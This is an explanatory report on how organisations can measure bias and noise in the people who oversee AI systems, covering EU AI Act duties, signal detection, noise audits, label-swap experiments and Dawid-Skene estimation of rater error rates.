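# Detecting and correcting systematic error in the human overseers of AI systems

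## Human overseers, their errors and the standards they can be judged by

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system produces or does, and step in when something is wrong. For example, a radiologist corrects a scan report that software drafted, or a programmer refuses to let a coding agent delete a folder. An overseer is any person whose judgement an organisation uses to approve, reject, rate or correct an AI system's output. Overseers also make errors, and many of these errors follow patterns. One reviewer might approve anything well written, while another grows suspicious of everything after a bad week. An organisation that knew the patterns could retrain people, reassign cases or change the instructions. To find them, it needs a way to tell good judgements from bad ones, but for much of what AI systems now produce, nobody has correct answers to compare the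 judgements with.

### Who oversees AI systems

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation names particular people to monitor a system and intervene. The paper considers oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Some overseers look at a system's overall performance, as when a developer notices that a model's accuracy has drifted and retrains it. But the judgements that a team can count and score come mostly from people who handle one item at a time.

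Some overseers rate training data by labelling examples or deciding which of two answers is better. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*), so a mistake that many raters share can pass into the model.

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, and its human reviewer decides whether the next step may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the company's coding agent asked for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file. The post also describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop reading. In August 2026 Anthropic made a more autonomous mode the default on several plans. Human oversight was already less common in complex tasks than in simple ones. According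 to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, some form of it covered 67% of tool calls in complex tasks on Anthropic's public programming interface, compared with 87% in simple ones.

Some overseers are professionals who sign off on an AI system's advice. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, software marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist accepts or overrides that reading, and a senior radiologist later audits the decisions. Both radiologists are overseers, and the first also uses the tool.

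*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that developers build many of these systems to outperform human experts, yet the same imperfect experts end up overseeing them. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight can introduce errors that the AI system did not make. Any method for judging overseers therefore has to allow that, on every item, either the AI or the person who overrules it may be wrong.

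### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14, quoted here from the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers, the firms that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The Act calls this automation bias; psychologists use the term for accepting a machine's answer while giving too little weight to evidence against it. Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to choose overseers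 with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product safety law. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, records only one harmonised standard published by October 2026, on quality management.

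Article 14 of the AI Act calls for awareness of automation bias but does not explicitly require fewer errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that awareness measures must still work in practice, because Article 14 demands effective oversight. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, likewise interprets "effective" as having a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes of testing for compliance. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that someone told the overseer about automation bias and that a stop button exists. This takes few resources but may not show whether oversight is effective. At the other, researchers have overseers monitor the system for a while and count how many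 faulty outputs the overseers catch. This takes many resources and requires the researchers to know which outputs are faulty.

### Bias and noise

Suppose an AI system rates the risk of a loan on a scale from 0 to 100, and four overseers correct the rating to 42, 48, 42 and 48. The right figure is 40, so their errors are +2, +8, +2 and +8. The average error, 5, is their bias. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, in one person or in a whole group. The judgements also each differ by 3 points from their own average of 45. Unwanted variation between judgements of the same case is called noise, whether it arises between people or in one person at different times. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is 3 here.

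A common measure of total error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors. It splits exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In the example, (4 + 64 + 4 + 64) / 4 = 34, which is 25 + 9. The split works because each error equals the bias (the average error) plus a deviation from it. Squaring that sum gives the bias squared, the deviation squared and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because the deviations do.

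Bias and noise call for different remedies. Averaging the four ratings removes the scatter but leaves an error of 5. Telling every rater to subtract 5 would remove that bias, but their ratings would still be scattered. A team can also measure noise without knowing the right answer, which it needs to measure bias. If the right answer were 60 instead of 40, the bias would change from 5 to −15, but the noise would still be 3.

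Opposite biases can cancel out in an average. An overseer who is too lenient with fluent text and equally harsh on clumsy text can have an average error of zero even though the errors are systematic. A team therefore has to compute bias separately for each person and each kind of case, which requires recording what kind of case each item is.

### Detection, false alarms, threshold and skill

Most oversight decisions are yes or no. Suppose two overseers each review the same 1,000 AI outputs, 100 of which are faulty.

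| | Faulty, flagged | Faulty, accepted | Sound, flagged | Sound, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 70 | 30 | 90 | 810 |
| Overseer B | 40 | 60 | 18 | 882 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty cases that an overseer flags, which is 70% for overseer A and 40% for overseer B. The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that an overseer flags, which is 10% for A and 2% for B. B finds far fewer faults but also raises far fewer false alarms, so the two may differ only in threshold, meaning how much suspicion each needs before flagging a case. Skill is how well an overseer tells faulty cases from sound ones, whatever the threshold.

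Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for this kind of problem, separates the two. It treats suspicion as a quantity that varies from item to item along a bell curve, with the curve for faulty items lying further up the scale. Skill is the distance between the two curves, and the threshold is the point on the scale above which the overseer flags. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas, where H is the detection rate, F the false alarm rate, and Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

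skill: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Both overseers have a d′ of 1.8, but their thresholds are 0.38 for A and 1.15 for B. On this model, which assumes two bell curves of equal width, B can tell faulty work from sound work as well as A can, but needs stronger evidence before reporting a fault. Training B to recognise faults would therefore not address the difference between them.

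This does not show up in plain accuracy. A is right on 88% of items and B on 92%, because sound items are so common that A's extra false alarms outnumber the extra faults it catches. Someone who flagged nothing would be right on 90%, which is more than A. A misses 30 fewer faults than B and raises 72 more false alarms, so A is the better overseer if a missed fault does more than 2.4 times the harm of a false alarm.

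People's thresholds for accepting a claim can also shift without a significant change in accuracy, so a test of accuracy alone can miss the shift. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help based on GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor skill differed significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone. Those who received only tools for exploring the evidence kept roughly the same threshold as people working alone. Knowledge of the task improved skill but had no effect on the threshold. The study scored people on finding themes in 20 short puzzles, so it does not measure how often they catch an AI's errors.

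### Why agreement with the AI cannot be the standard

How often an overseer agrees with the AI is the easiest number to collect about them, and Benk and Miller note that evaluations of decision aids frequently use it. But it fails as a measure of good oversight, as simple arithmetic can show.

Let the AI be wrong on 10% of items. An overseer who always agrees scores 100% and catches nothing. An overseer who catches every error and never raises a false alarm scores 90%. So does one who flags every tenth item without reading it. In general, if p is the share of faulty items,

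agreement = 1 − [p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate]

and every fault that an overseer catches lowers the score. A and B, equal in skill, agree with the AI on 84% and 94% of items. An organisation that rewarded agreement would be paying its reviewers to raise their thresholds until they flagged nothing. Gaube and colleagues already warn of productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs.

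A high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic takes this as a sign that manual review can become a habit, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3% of the commands were dangerous and users refused exactly those, the approval rate would also be 97%. To measure automation bias directly, researchers need to test overseers on items whose correct answers the researchers know.

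An overseer who disagrees with the AI can still be wrong. B, for example, mistakenly flagged 18 sound items. A disagreement is a reason to check the item against a standard that does not depend on the AI's answer.

### What can serve as a reference standard

A reference standard is whatever a team uses to decide whether a judgement was right. Every possible standard has weaknesses, and which weakness matters most depends on the work.

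Consistency is the easiest standard to apply. The team shows one overseer the same item twice, some weeks apart, or gives it to two overseers separately. If the question has one right answer and the verdicts differ, at least one verdict is wrong, and the team doesn't need to know which. This measures noise but not bias, because an overseer who accepts everything is perfectly consistent.

With several judges and many items, statistical methods can estimate each judge's error rates from the pattern of who disagrees with whom, even without an answer key. The simplest versions assume that judges err independently. Correlated errors, which several judges, or a judge and an AI, tend to make on the same cases, violate this assumption. If four out of five reviewers accept the same plausible falsehood, the method may treat their verdict as true and record an error for the reviewer who caught it. Counting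 the AI as a judge is risky for the same reason, because reviewers who rely on it will share its errors.

Later outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults or a patient sent home has a heart attack, do not depend on anyone's opinion. But they arrive slowly and are partly a matter of luck, since a sound loan can fail. They are also visible only for cases decided one way, such as defendants whom a judge released, a problem known as selective labels. AI review teams can easily create this problem. If a team rechecks only what overseer A flagged, it will find that 70 of 160 flags were correct but learn nothing about the 30 faults among the 840 items that A accepted. To estimate A's detection rate, the team also needs to recheck a random sample of accepted items.

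Overseers are also hard to compare by outcomes, because the best reviewer may get the hardest cases. Quasi-random assignment helps, because when cases reach judges regardless of content, for instance by a duty rota, each judge receives a similar mix and the team can compare their results. A team that controls its own queue can assign items at random.

Planted cases are items with a known answer that a team mixes unannounced into ordinary work. They measure the detection rate directly and help where real faults are rare. A detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way if measured on 100 faulty items, and about 28 points if measured on ten. But somebody has to invent or select the faults, so the test covers only known kinds of fault. Overseers may also learn to spot the plants.

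The last resort is often a panel of experts with more time or information than the overseer had. Panels are expensive, and experts with the same training as the overseer may share the same blind spots. Panel members should also decide before they see the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own. If the AI's answers influenced the panel, overseers would again be judged by whether they agree with the AI.

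Some questions have no factual answer for even a good panel to find. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring case from Langer, Baum and Schlicker's *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024). A provider declares its system fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system then invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. An overseer who approves that shortlist has erred by the provider's rule, but the approval might be acceptable under EU non-discrimination law, which relies more on context than on such ratios. Laux and Ruschemeier add that in court proceedings, only another legal procedure can assess the outcome. In such cases, a review team can still measure how consistent its overseers are, but it has no grounds for recording either verdict as an error until someone with authority settles which rule applies.

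## Insurance underwriters and school graders: inconsistency measured without correct answers

An insurance underwriter sets a premium from a description of the customer. Nobody can look up the right premium, and one customer's claims reveal little about it. But if two underwriters at the same company price the same customer very differently, at least one of them is wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the decision researcher Olivier Sibony and the law professor Cass Sunstein based a method, the noise audit, on this fact in their book *Noise* (2021). People who do the same job judge the same cases separately, and the organisation measures how far their answers differ.

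### The audit at an insurance company

In the book's best-known example, underwriters at one insurer priced the same invented customers. Their premiums differed by a median of 55%, and the payouts set by claims adjusters differed by 43%, according to the strategy+business review *How noisy is your company?* (2021). The percentage is the gap between two figures divided by their average. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* gives the example of one underwriter setting a premium of $9,500 a year and another $16,700. The $7,200 gap is 55% of the $13,100 average. The company's executives had expected a difference of about 10%, such as $9,500 against $10,500.

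At least one of the quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 is off by $3,600 or more, whatever the right premium is. Such errors do not cancel out across customers, because a premium that is too high loses business and one that is too low wins business at a loss. One senior executive estimated the annual cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

An audit starts with people whose judgements ought to be interchangeable, such as the doctors in one emergency department. A project team writes realistic cases that each require a precise answer, such as a dollar amount. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, a guide to the procedure, advises the team to call the exercise a "decision making study" and to promise that individual answers will stay anonymous. Participants work at the same time but separately. The team then calculates the noise and splits it into components. It also looks for causes, such as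 poor training or unclear policies, in the participants' answers to a questionnaire, and reports to the managers who commissioned the audit.

Participants have to work separately because people adjust to each other. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes three colleagues forecasting inflation. If they write their forecasts down separately, they differ widely, but if the boss speaks first, the others move towards the boss's number, and their disagreement persists but can't be measured.

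### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Suppose three underwriters each price the same four customers twice, some weeks apart. The table gives each underwriter's average premium for each customer, in thousands of dollars.

| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 | Customer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter P | 13 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| Underwriter Q | 20 | 18 | 24 | 22 | 21 |
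| Underwriter R | 21 | 25 | 22 | 28 | 24 |
| Average | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 21 |

Level noise is the variation between the judges' averages. P's average is 3 below the overall average of 21, Q's is equal to it and R's is 3 above. The mean of the squared deviations is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6.

Pattern noise is the variation that arises because judges react differently to particular cases. If P charged each customer 3 less than the average for that customer, P's prices would be 15, 17, 19 and 21. P's actual prices are 13, 17, 20 and 22, so the differences are −2, 0, +1 and +1. The same subtraction gives +2, −2, +2 and −2 for Q, and 0, +2, −3 and +1 for R. The squares of these twelve differences average 3. Some of the differences change how the customers rank. Q considers customer 1 a worse risk than customer 2, while P and R think the opposite.

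Occasion noise is the variation in one judge over time. Let the two premiums that an underwriter set for the same customer always lie 2 apart, so that each is 1 away from their average. The squared deviation is then 1, and the parts add up:

noise² = 6 (level) + 3 (stable pattern) + 1 (occasion) = 10

The noise is the square root of 10, or about $3,200. Kahneman and his co-authors count occasion noise as part of pattern noise, so their formula has only two terms: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², which here is 6 + 4. *Precision in the Face of Noise* applies this formula to cancer radiotherapy. An audit in which everyone judges each case once cannot separate the 3 from the 1. Even with two rounds, some occasion noise stays in the averages and inflates the other parts, so a real audit needs more repeats or a statistical correction.

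Separating the kinds of noise matters because each has a different remedy. P and R may only need to learn where they stand relative to their colleagues. Q's unusual ranking suggests that the guidelines are unclear about some feature of customer 1 or 2. A manager who found occasion noise would look at workload or time of day. In medicine, the review *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* found mostly level noise and stable pattern noise, with less occasion noise. But occasion noise turns up even where people expect none. According to strategy+business, fingerprint examiners sometimes change their opinion when they see the same prints again weeks later.

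The bottom row of the table also varies, but that isn't noise, because riskier customers should pay more. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily a formula can count such variation as noise. Suppose all annotators agree that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not. The average labels of the sentences then have a standard deviation of 0.49, although nobody disagrees. The paper's audit covered the human labels that researchers use to score AI systems. Noise in those labels shifted the estimated performance of ChatGPT by more than 4 percent, and in some cases it shifted the estimated performance of people by almost 10 percent.

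Some teams that collect human ratings of AI output already repeat items. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used five duplicated questions to check each annotator's consistency. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, depending on the question. Either the delay or the new order could have caused a change, so these figures are an upper estimate of each effect alone.

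### Changing only the label

Reversing the order of two responses should not change how people judge them. Label-swap experiments test the effect of such irrelevant details systematically. Researchers keep the rest of a case fixed, vary one detail at random, and compare the average judgements.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used this method to test whether teachers correct an AI's marking errors as readily as a colleague's. They preregistered the experiment and recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. For about half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient.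 The survey randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

The outcome, called the grading fairness gap, was the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. With the harsh mark, the gap averaged 1.386 points under the colleague's label and 1.586 under the AI label, a difference of 0.200 points, or 14% of the colleague-label average. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county, the difference was 0.300 points (95% confidence interval 0.104 to 0.496), or 22% of the same average. Teachers were therefore more willing to let an unfairly low mark stand when they thought an AI had given it. With the lenient mark, the adjusted difference was −0.108 points (interval −0.627 to 0.412), so the experiment found no clear effect.

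This experiment had a fair mark, but a team could detect the effect of the label without one. Let t be the fair mark, and let A and H be the average marks that teachers give under the AI label and the human label. The bias is A − t under the AI label and H − t under the human label. The difference between the two biases is A − H, which does not depend on t. If A and H differ by more than chance would explain, at least one group is biased, whatever the fair mark is. The team needs the fair mark only to tell which group is more biased.

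The argument fails if the label is relevant. A reviewer who knows that the AI makes fewer mistakes than a colleague has a good reason to trust it more. The Greek teachers had no such reason, because the list of correct answers was all they needed. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, avoided this problem by holding accuracy constant. They gave 372 Danish family doctors a diagnostic signal about invented patients with a possible urinary infection, and varied only whether the signal appeared as an AI prediction or a common dipstick test result.

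A label swap can also miss most of the error. Teachers who believed that a colleague had set the harsh mark were still 1.386 points away from the fair mark on average, even though they could see which answers were right or wrong. When the mark was too lenient, teachers were about 1.9 points away under either label. A team without the fair marks would have found no label effect among the teachers shown a lenient mark and might have concluded that they graded accurately, although their errors were the largest in the experiment.

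The reasons for the effect are less certain than the effect itself. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to a belief that the AI was competent, but they also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both scenarios. Teachers gave these ratings after marking, so they may partly reflect the marks just given. The experiment could not identify individual teachers who defer to AI, because each marked only one exercise. The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was statistically significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who reported high technological literacy. It was not significant among older, less educated or less technologically literate teachers, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons.

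### A formula that copies its judge

A team can also reduce a judge's inconsistency without correct answers. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used judgements that 29 clinical psychologists had made about 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists had seen only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses.

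Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's predictions correlated 0.31. The gain is small, but 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were modeled on. The share was also 86% when Goldberg fitted the formulas on half of the patients and tested them on the other half, and it was still 72% when he fitted them on only a tenth.

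The psychologist's accuracy splits into two parts:

judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

formula's accuracy = G × Re

Re is how well the best possible formula of this kind predicts the diagnoses (0.46), and Rs is how well the judge's formula predicts the judge (0.77). G is the agreement between those two formulas (0.68). C is the agreement between what they leave unexplained (0.08), so it captures any valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express. The typical judge's formula therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The judge applies the same policy inconsistently, which lowers the score to 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24. Insight beyond the formula adds back about 0.05, for a total close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. The formula predicts better than these psychologists because their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than their additional insight raised it. A judge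 with enough insight of that kind would predict better than the formula.

The formula keeps the judge's bias because its weights come from the judge. If a psychologist consistently gives one scale too much weight, the formula will too. Fitting also makes the formula's average rating equal to the judge's average on the cases used, so a formula fitted to underwriter R in the table would average $24,000, as R does. It would remove most of R's occasion noise but not change R's level. Goldberg's results could not have shown an error of level, because a correlation does not change when a judge adds the same amount to every rating.

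*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* presents evidence that even formulas with intuitive or equal weights predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition. Averaging many judges is another way to remove inconsistency, though it required all 29 psychologists to judge every patient. Their average reached 0.35, more than the typical formula, and a formula fitted to that average did no better (0.33).

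### Judges who agree and are all wrong

When people disagree about the same case, at least one of them is wrong, but they can all agree and still be wrong. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* attributes this point to Kahneman and his co-authors.

In Goldberg's data, for example, averaging 29 psychologists removed most of their inconsistency, but the result, 0.35, was still well below the 0.44 achieved by a simple sum and difference of five questionnaire scales. The psychologists as a group were misusing some of the information, and comparing them with one another could not have revealed this. Goldberg also found no relationship between how predictable the psychologists were and how accurate they were.

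The danger is greater for overseers of AI, because reviewers who all see the same risk score before they judge may move towards it, as Sibony's forecasters move towards their boss's view. This reduces noise whether or not the score is right.

### What an AI review team would duplicate, repeat and relabel

For a noise audit, the team sends a random sample of AI outputs to several reviewers, who can't see each other's verdicts. It works better to have reviewers score how serious a fault is than to ask for a yes or no, but a team can also code a flag as 1 and an acceptance as 0. With that coding, level noise is the variation in how often reviewers flag the same items. If the AI also gives its own verdict, such as a diagnosis, the team should hide it from a random half of the reviewers. Less noise among those who see it could mean that it helps them or that they copy it, and the team can only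 tell which by using an outside standard.

To measure occasion noise, the team has to send some items back to the same reviewer weeks later, without notice and with names or other surface details changed so that the reviewer doesn't recognise them. The team records the date, the time and the number of items the reviewer had already handled that day. It compares the reviewer's second verdict with the first, so disagreeing with the AI never counts as an error in itself.

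For a label swap, the team copies items and attributes each copy at random to an AI or to a colleague, keeping everything else the same. The copies must not feed into real decisions, since half of the labels will be false. The team should include outputs that are too harsh as well as too lenient, or too cautious as well as too bold, because the Greek teachers reacted to the label in only one direction. The team should expect to learn about the group long before it learns about individuals. Goulas and colleagues needed 677 teachers to measure the 0.3-point effect to within about 0.2 points either way. If one reviewer's marks vary about as much as the marks of different teachers did, measuring that reviewer's bias as precisely would take several hundred items.

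Goldberg's method requires no extra judgements, but the team must record each item's features as numbers, such as its length, subject and number of cited sources. The team can then fit a formula to a reviewer's past decisions and find the verdicts that depart furthest from that reviewer's usual practice. Such a departure might be a lapse of attention or an insight the formula cannot express, so it is a reason to show the item to the reviewer again, not to overrule them.

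## Doctors rating the same patients: error rates estimated from disagreement

A noise audit can show that two judges disagree, but not which of them is wrong. A third judge can help. If A usually agrees with B and with C, but B and C often disagree with each other, A is probably the most accurate. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) turned this idea into a method that estimates every judge's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. If the judges share mistakes, as people who all consult the same AI are likely to, the method can rank the best judge last.

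### Agreement beyond chance

The usual first summary of how far judges differ is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but it misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 AI outputs, and only 2 outputs get a flag from both. The reviewers agree on those 2 and on the 82 that neither flags, which makes 84%. Yet two people who each flagged a random tenth of the outputs would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

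kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure, equal to 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works with more than two raters, missing ratings, and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. Here alpha is 0.12.

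For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual points from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. When two scientists judged whether the same point was correct, they agreed on 84.7% of the human reviewers' points and 87.6% of the AI's. The kappas were much further apart, at 0.12 and 0.47. They imply that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement on the human points and 77% on the AI's. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81 for the human points and 0.84 for the AI's. A low kappa can therefore mean that one answer was rare, so a team should check the underlying counts before concluding that its reviewers are careless.

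These coefficients don't measure accuracy, because reviewers can agree and all be wrong. *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989) shows that agreement can give either a direct estimate of accuracy or only an upper bound on it, depending on how the ratings come about.

### Estimating the judges and the answers together

In Dawid and Skene's data, five anaesthetists graded the health of 45 patients before surgery. They worked from a standard form about each patient and used a four-point scale. The first anaesthetist graded all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the others graded them once, so each patient had seven grades but no known true grade.

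Two things are unknown here: how each anaesthetist errs, and which grade each patient deserves. Either would be easy to work out from the other. The analyst therefore starts with a guess at the true grades and alternates between the two:

1. Give each patient provisional probabilities based on the vote. A patient with five grades of 2 and two of 3 starts with a 71% chance of being a true 2 and a 29% chance of being a true 3.
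2. Draw up a table of error rates for each anaesthetist, with one row for each true grade. The row shows how often the anaesthetist gives such patients a 1, 2, 3 or 4. The patient in step 1 counts as 0.71 of a patient in row 2 and 0.29 of a patient in row 3. Also estimate how common each true grade is.
3. Use the tables to recalculate each patient's probabilities, then go back to step 2. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

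Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. For each possible true grade k, the analyst multiplies

(share of patients whose true grade is k) × (how often rater 1 gives such patients the grade that rater 1 gave) × (the same for rater 2) × …

and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Multiplying the raters' terms is correct only if, among patients with the same true grade, one rater's mistake makes another rater's mistake no more likely. Statisticians call the procedure expectation–maximisation, and Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

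The tables determine how much weight each rater's grades get. A rater who grades at random has identical rows, so that rater's term is the same for every k and drops out. A consistently harsh rater still provides information. Suppose that higher grades mean sicker patients, and that one anaesthetist gives a 3 to 80% of the true 2s but to only 10% of the true 3s, most of whom get a 4. A 3 from this anaesthetist is eight times as likely for a true 2 as for a true 3, so it is evidence for a 2. Suppose also that true 2s and true 3s are equally common, and that a colleague grades 85% of each correctly and mistakes one for the other in 10% of cases. If the colleague gives a patient a 2, the chance of a true 2 is 0.85 / 0.95, or 89%. If the harsh anaesthetist then gives the same patient a 3, the chance rises to 99%, whereas a simple average of the two grades would be 2.5.

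*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) refits the model to the original data. It estimates that the first anaesthetist gave a grade of 1 to 86% of the patients whose true grade was 1, and a grade of 2 to another 10%. Most of the anaesthetists' errors were off by one grade. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model left almost no doubt about the true grade. For one of the other five, it gave a 60% chance of a 2 and a 40% chance of a 1.

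The same paper analyses five dentists who looked for tooth decay on X-rays. All five judged 1,880 of the teeth healthy, but on another 789 the fifth dentist alone saw decay. According to the model, the first four dentists recognised healthy teeth very well and decayed teeth less well, while the fifth was much better at recognising decayed teeth than healthy ones. In the terms used for overseers, the fifth dentist had a high detection rate and a high false alarm rate. A majority vote would have discarded all 789 warnings, and a single accuracy score would have hidden the difference between the dentists.

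An analyst cannot rule out from the votes alone that every rater is usually wrong, because swapping the labels of the true grades would explain the votes equally well. The analyst therefore has to assume that raters are mostly right. Pullin and colleagues do this with a weak starting belief, equivalent to adding about eight imaginary ratings to each row of a rater's table, 60% of them correct. The imaginary ratings also prevent estimates of exactly 0% or 100%, which the original procedure often produces. A later version, the hierarchical Dawid–Skene model, shares information between the raters' tables, which helps when some raters have judged few cases.

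Independence is doubtful even in the original data, because three of the seven grades for each patient came from the first anaesthetist. An anaesthetist who misreads a form may well misread it the same way weeks later, which would be the same kind of stable pattern noise seen among underwriters in an insurer's audit. The model counts the three grades as separate evidence, so any mistakes they share pull the estimated true grades towards the first anaesthetist's opinions and make that anaesthetist look too accurate.

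### Three raters, worked by hand

For three raters and yes/no questions, a little algebra can replace the alternating steps. Assume that the raters err independently, that each is equally likely to err whichever answer is true, and that all of them do better than chance. If two raters are right with probabilities a and b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). It follows that

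c = 2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third cancels everything about B and C:

(2a − 1)² for A = c(AB) × c(AC) / c(BC) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a − 1 is 0.8, and A is right on 90% of items. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

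Walter and Irwig warn that if a hospital treats its most senior doctor's ratings as correct, its estimates of everyone else's error rates will be biased. If A's ratings were treated as correct, B would score 74% instead of 80%, and C would score 66% instead of 70%. A perfect fourth rater would score only 90%.

Now suppose B and C share a blind spot, such as a kind of plausible error that both tend to accept. Their accuracies stay the same and A's errors are still independent of theirs, but B and C are both wrong on 15% of items instead of 6%. They therefore agree on 80% of items, and c(BC) rises from 0.24 to 0.60.

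| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The method now ranks A, the best rater, last. On a fifth of all items, B and C agree and A disagrees. The method estimates a 98% chance that B and C are right on those items, but A is right on about two thirds of them. B's estimated accuracy is so high that B's vote decides every item, which makes the combined verdicts right on 80% of items, compared with 90% from following A alone.

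The team could not detect this from the votes, because three agreement rates are just enough to determine three accuracies, and so the model fits the data perfectly in both cases. With a fourth rater, D, the team could check, because independent errors would make c(AB) × c(CD) equal to c(BC) × c(AD). A blind spot that only B and C share would break this equality, but one that all four raters share might not.

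Knowing each rater's true accuracy would not solve the problem either. Given the correct figures of 90%, 80% and 70% for A, B and C, a team that still assumed that the raters err independently would calculate a 51% chance that B and C are right when they outvote A. It would therefore side against A, who is right on two thirds of those items. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a more extreme case with three raters, in which an analyst who assumes independence becomes almost certain of the wrong answer.

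### Panels that consult the same AI

An AI system can create such a blind spot among its reviewers. Suppose B and C read the AI's suggestion before judging, but A does not. B and C will then share some of the AI's mistakes, which will raise their estimated accuracies and lower A's. A team that applied the method would in effect penalise A for disagreeing with the AI, even though the AI's answers are not used in the calculation.

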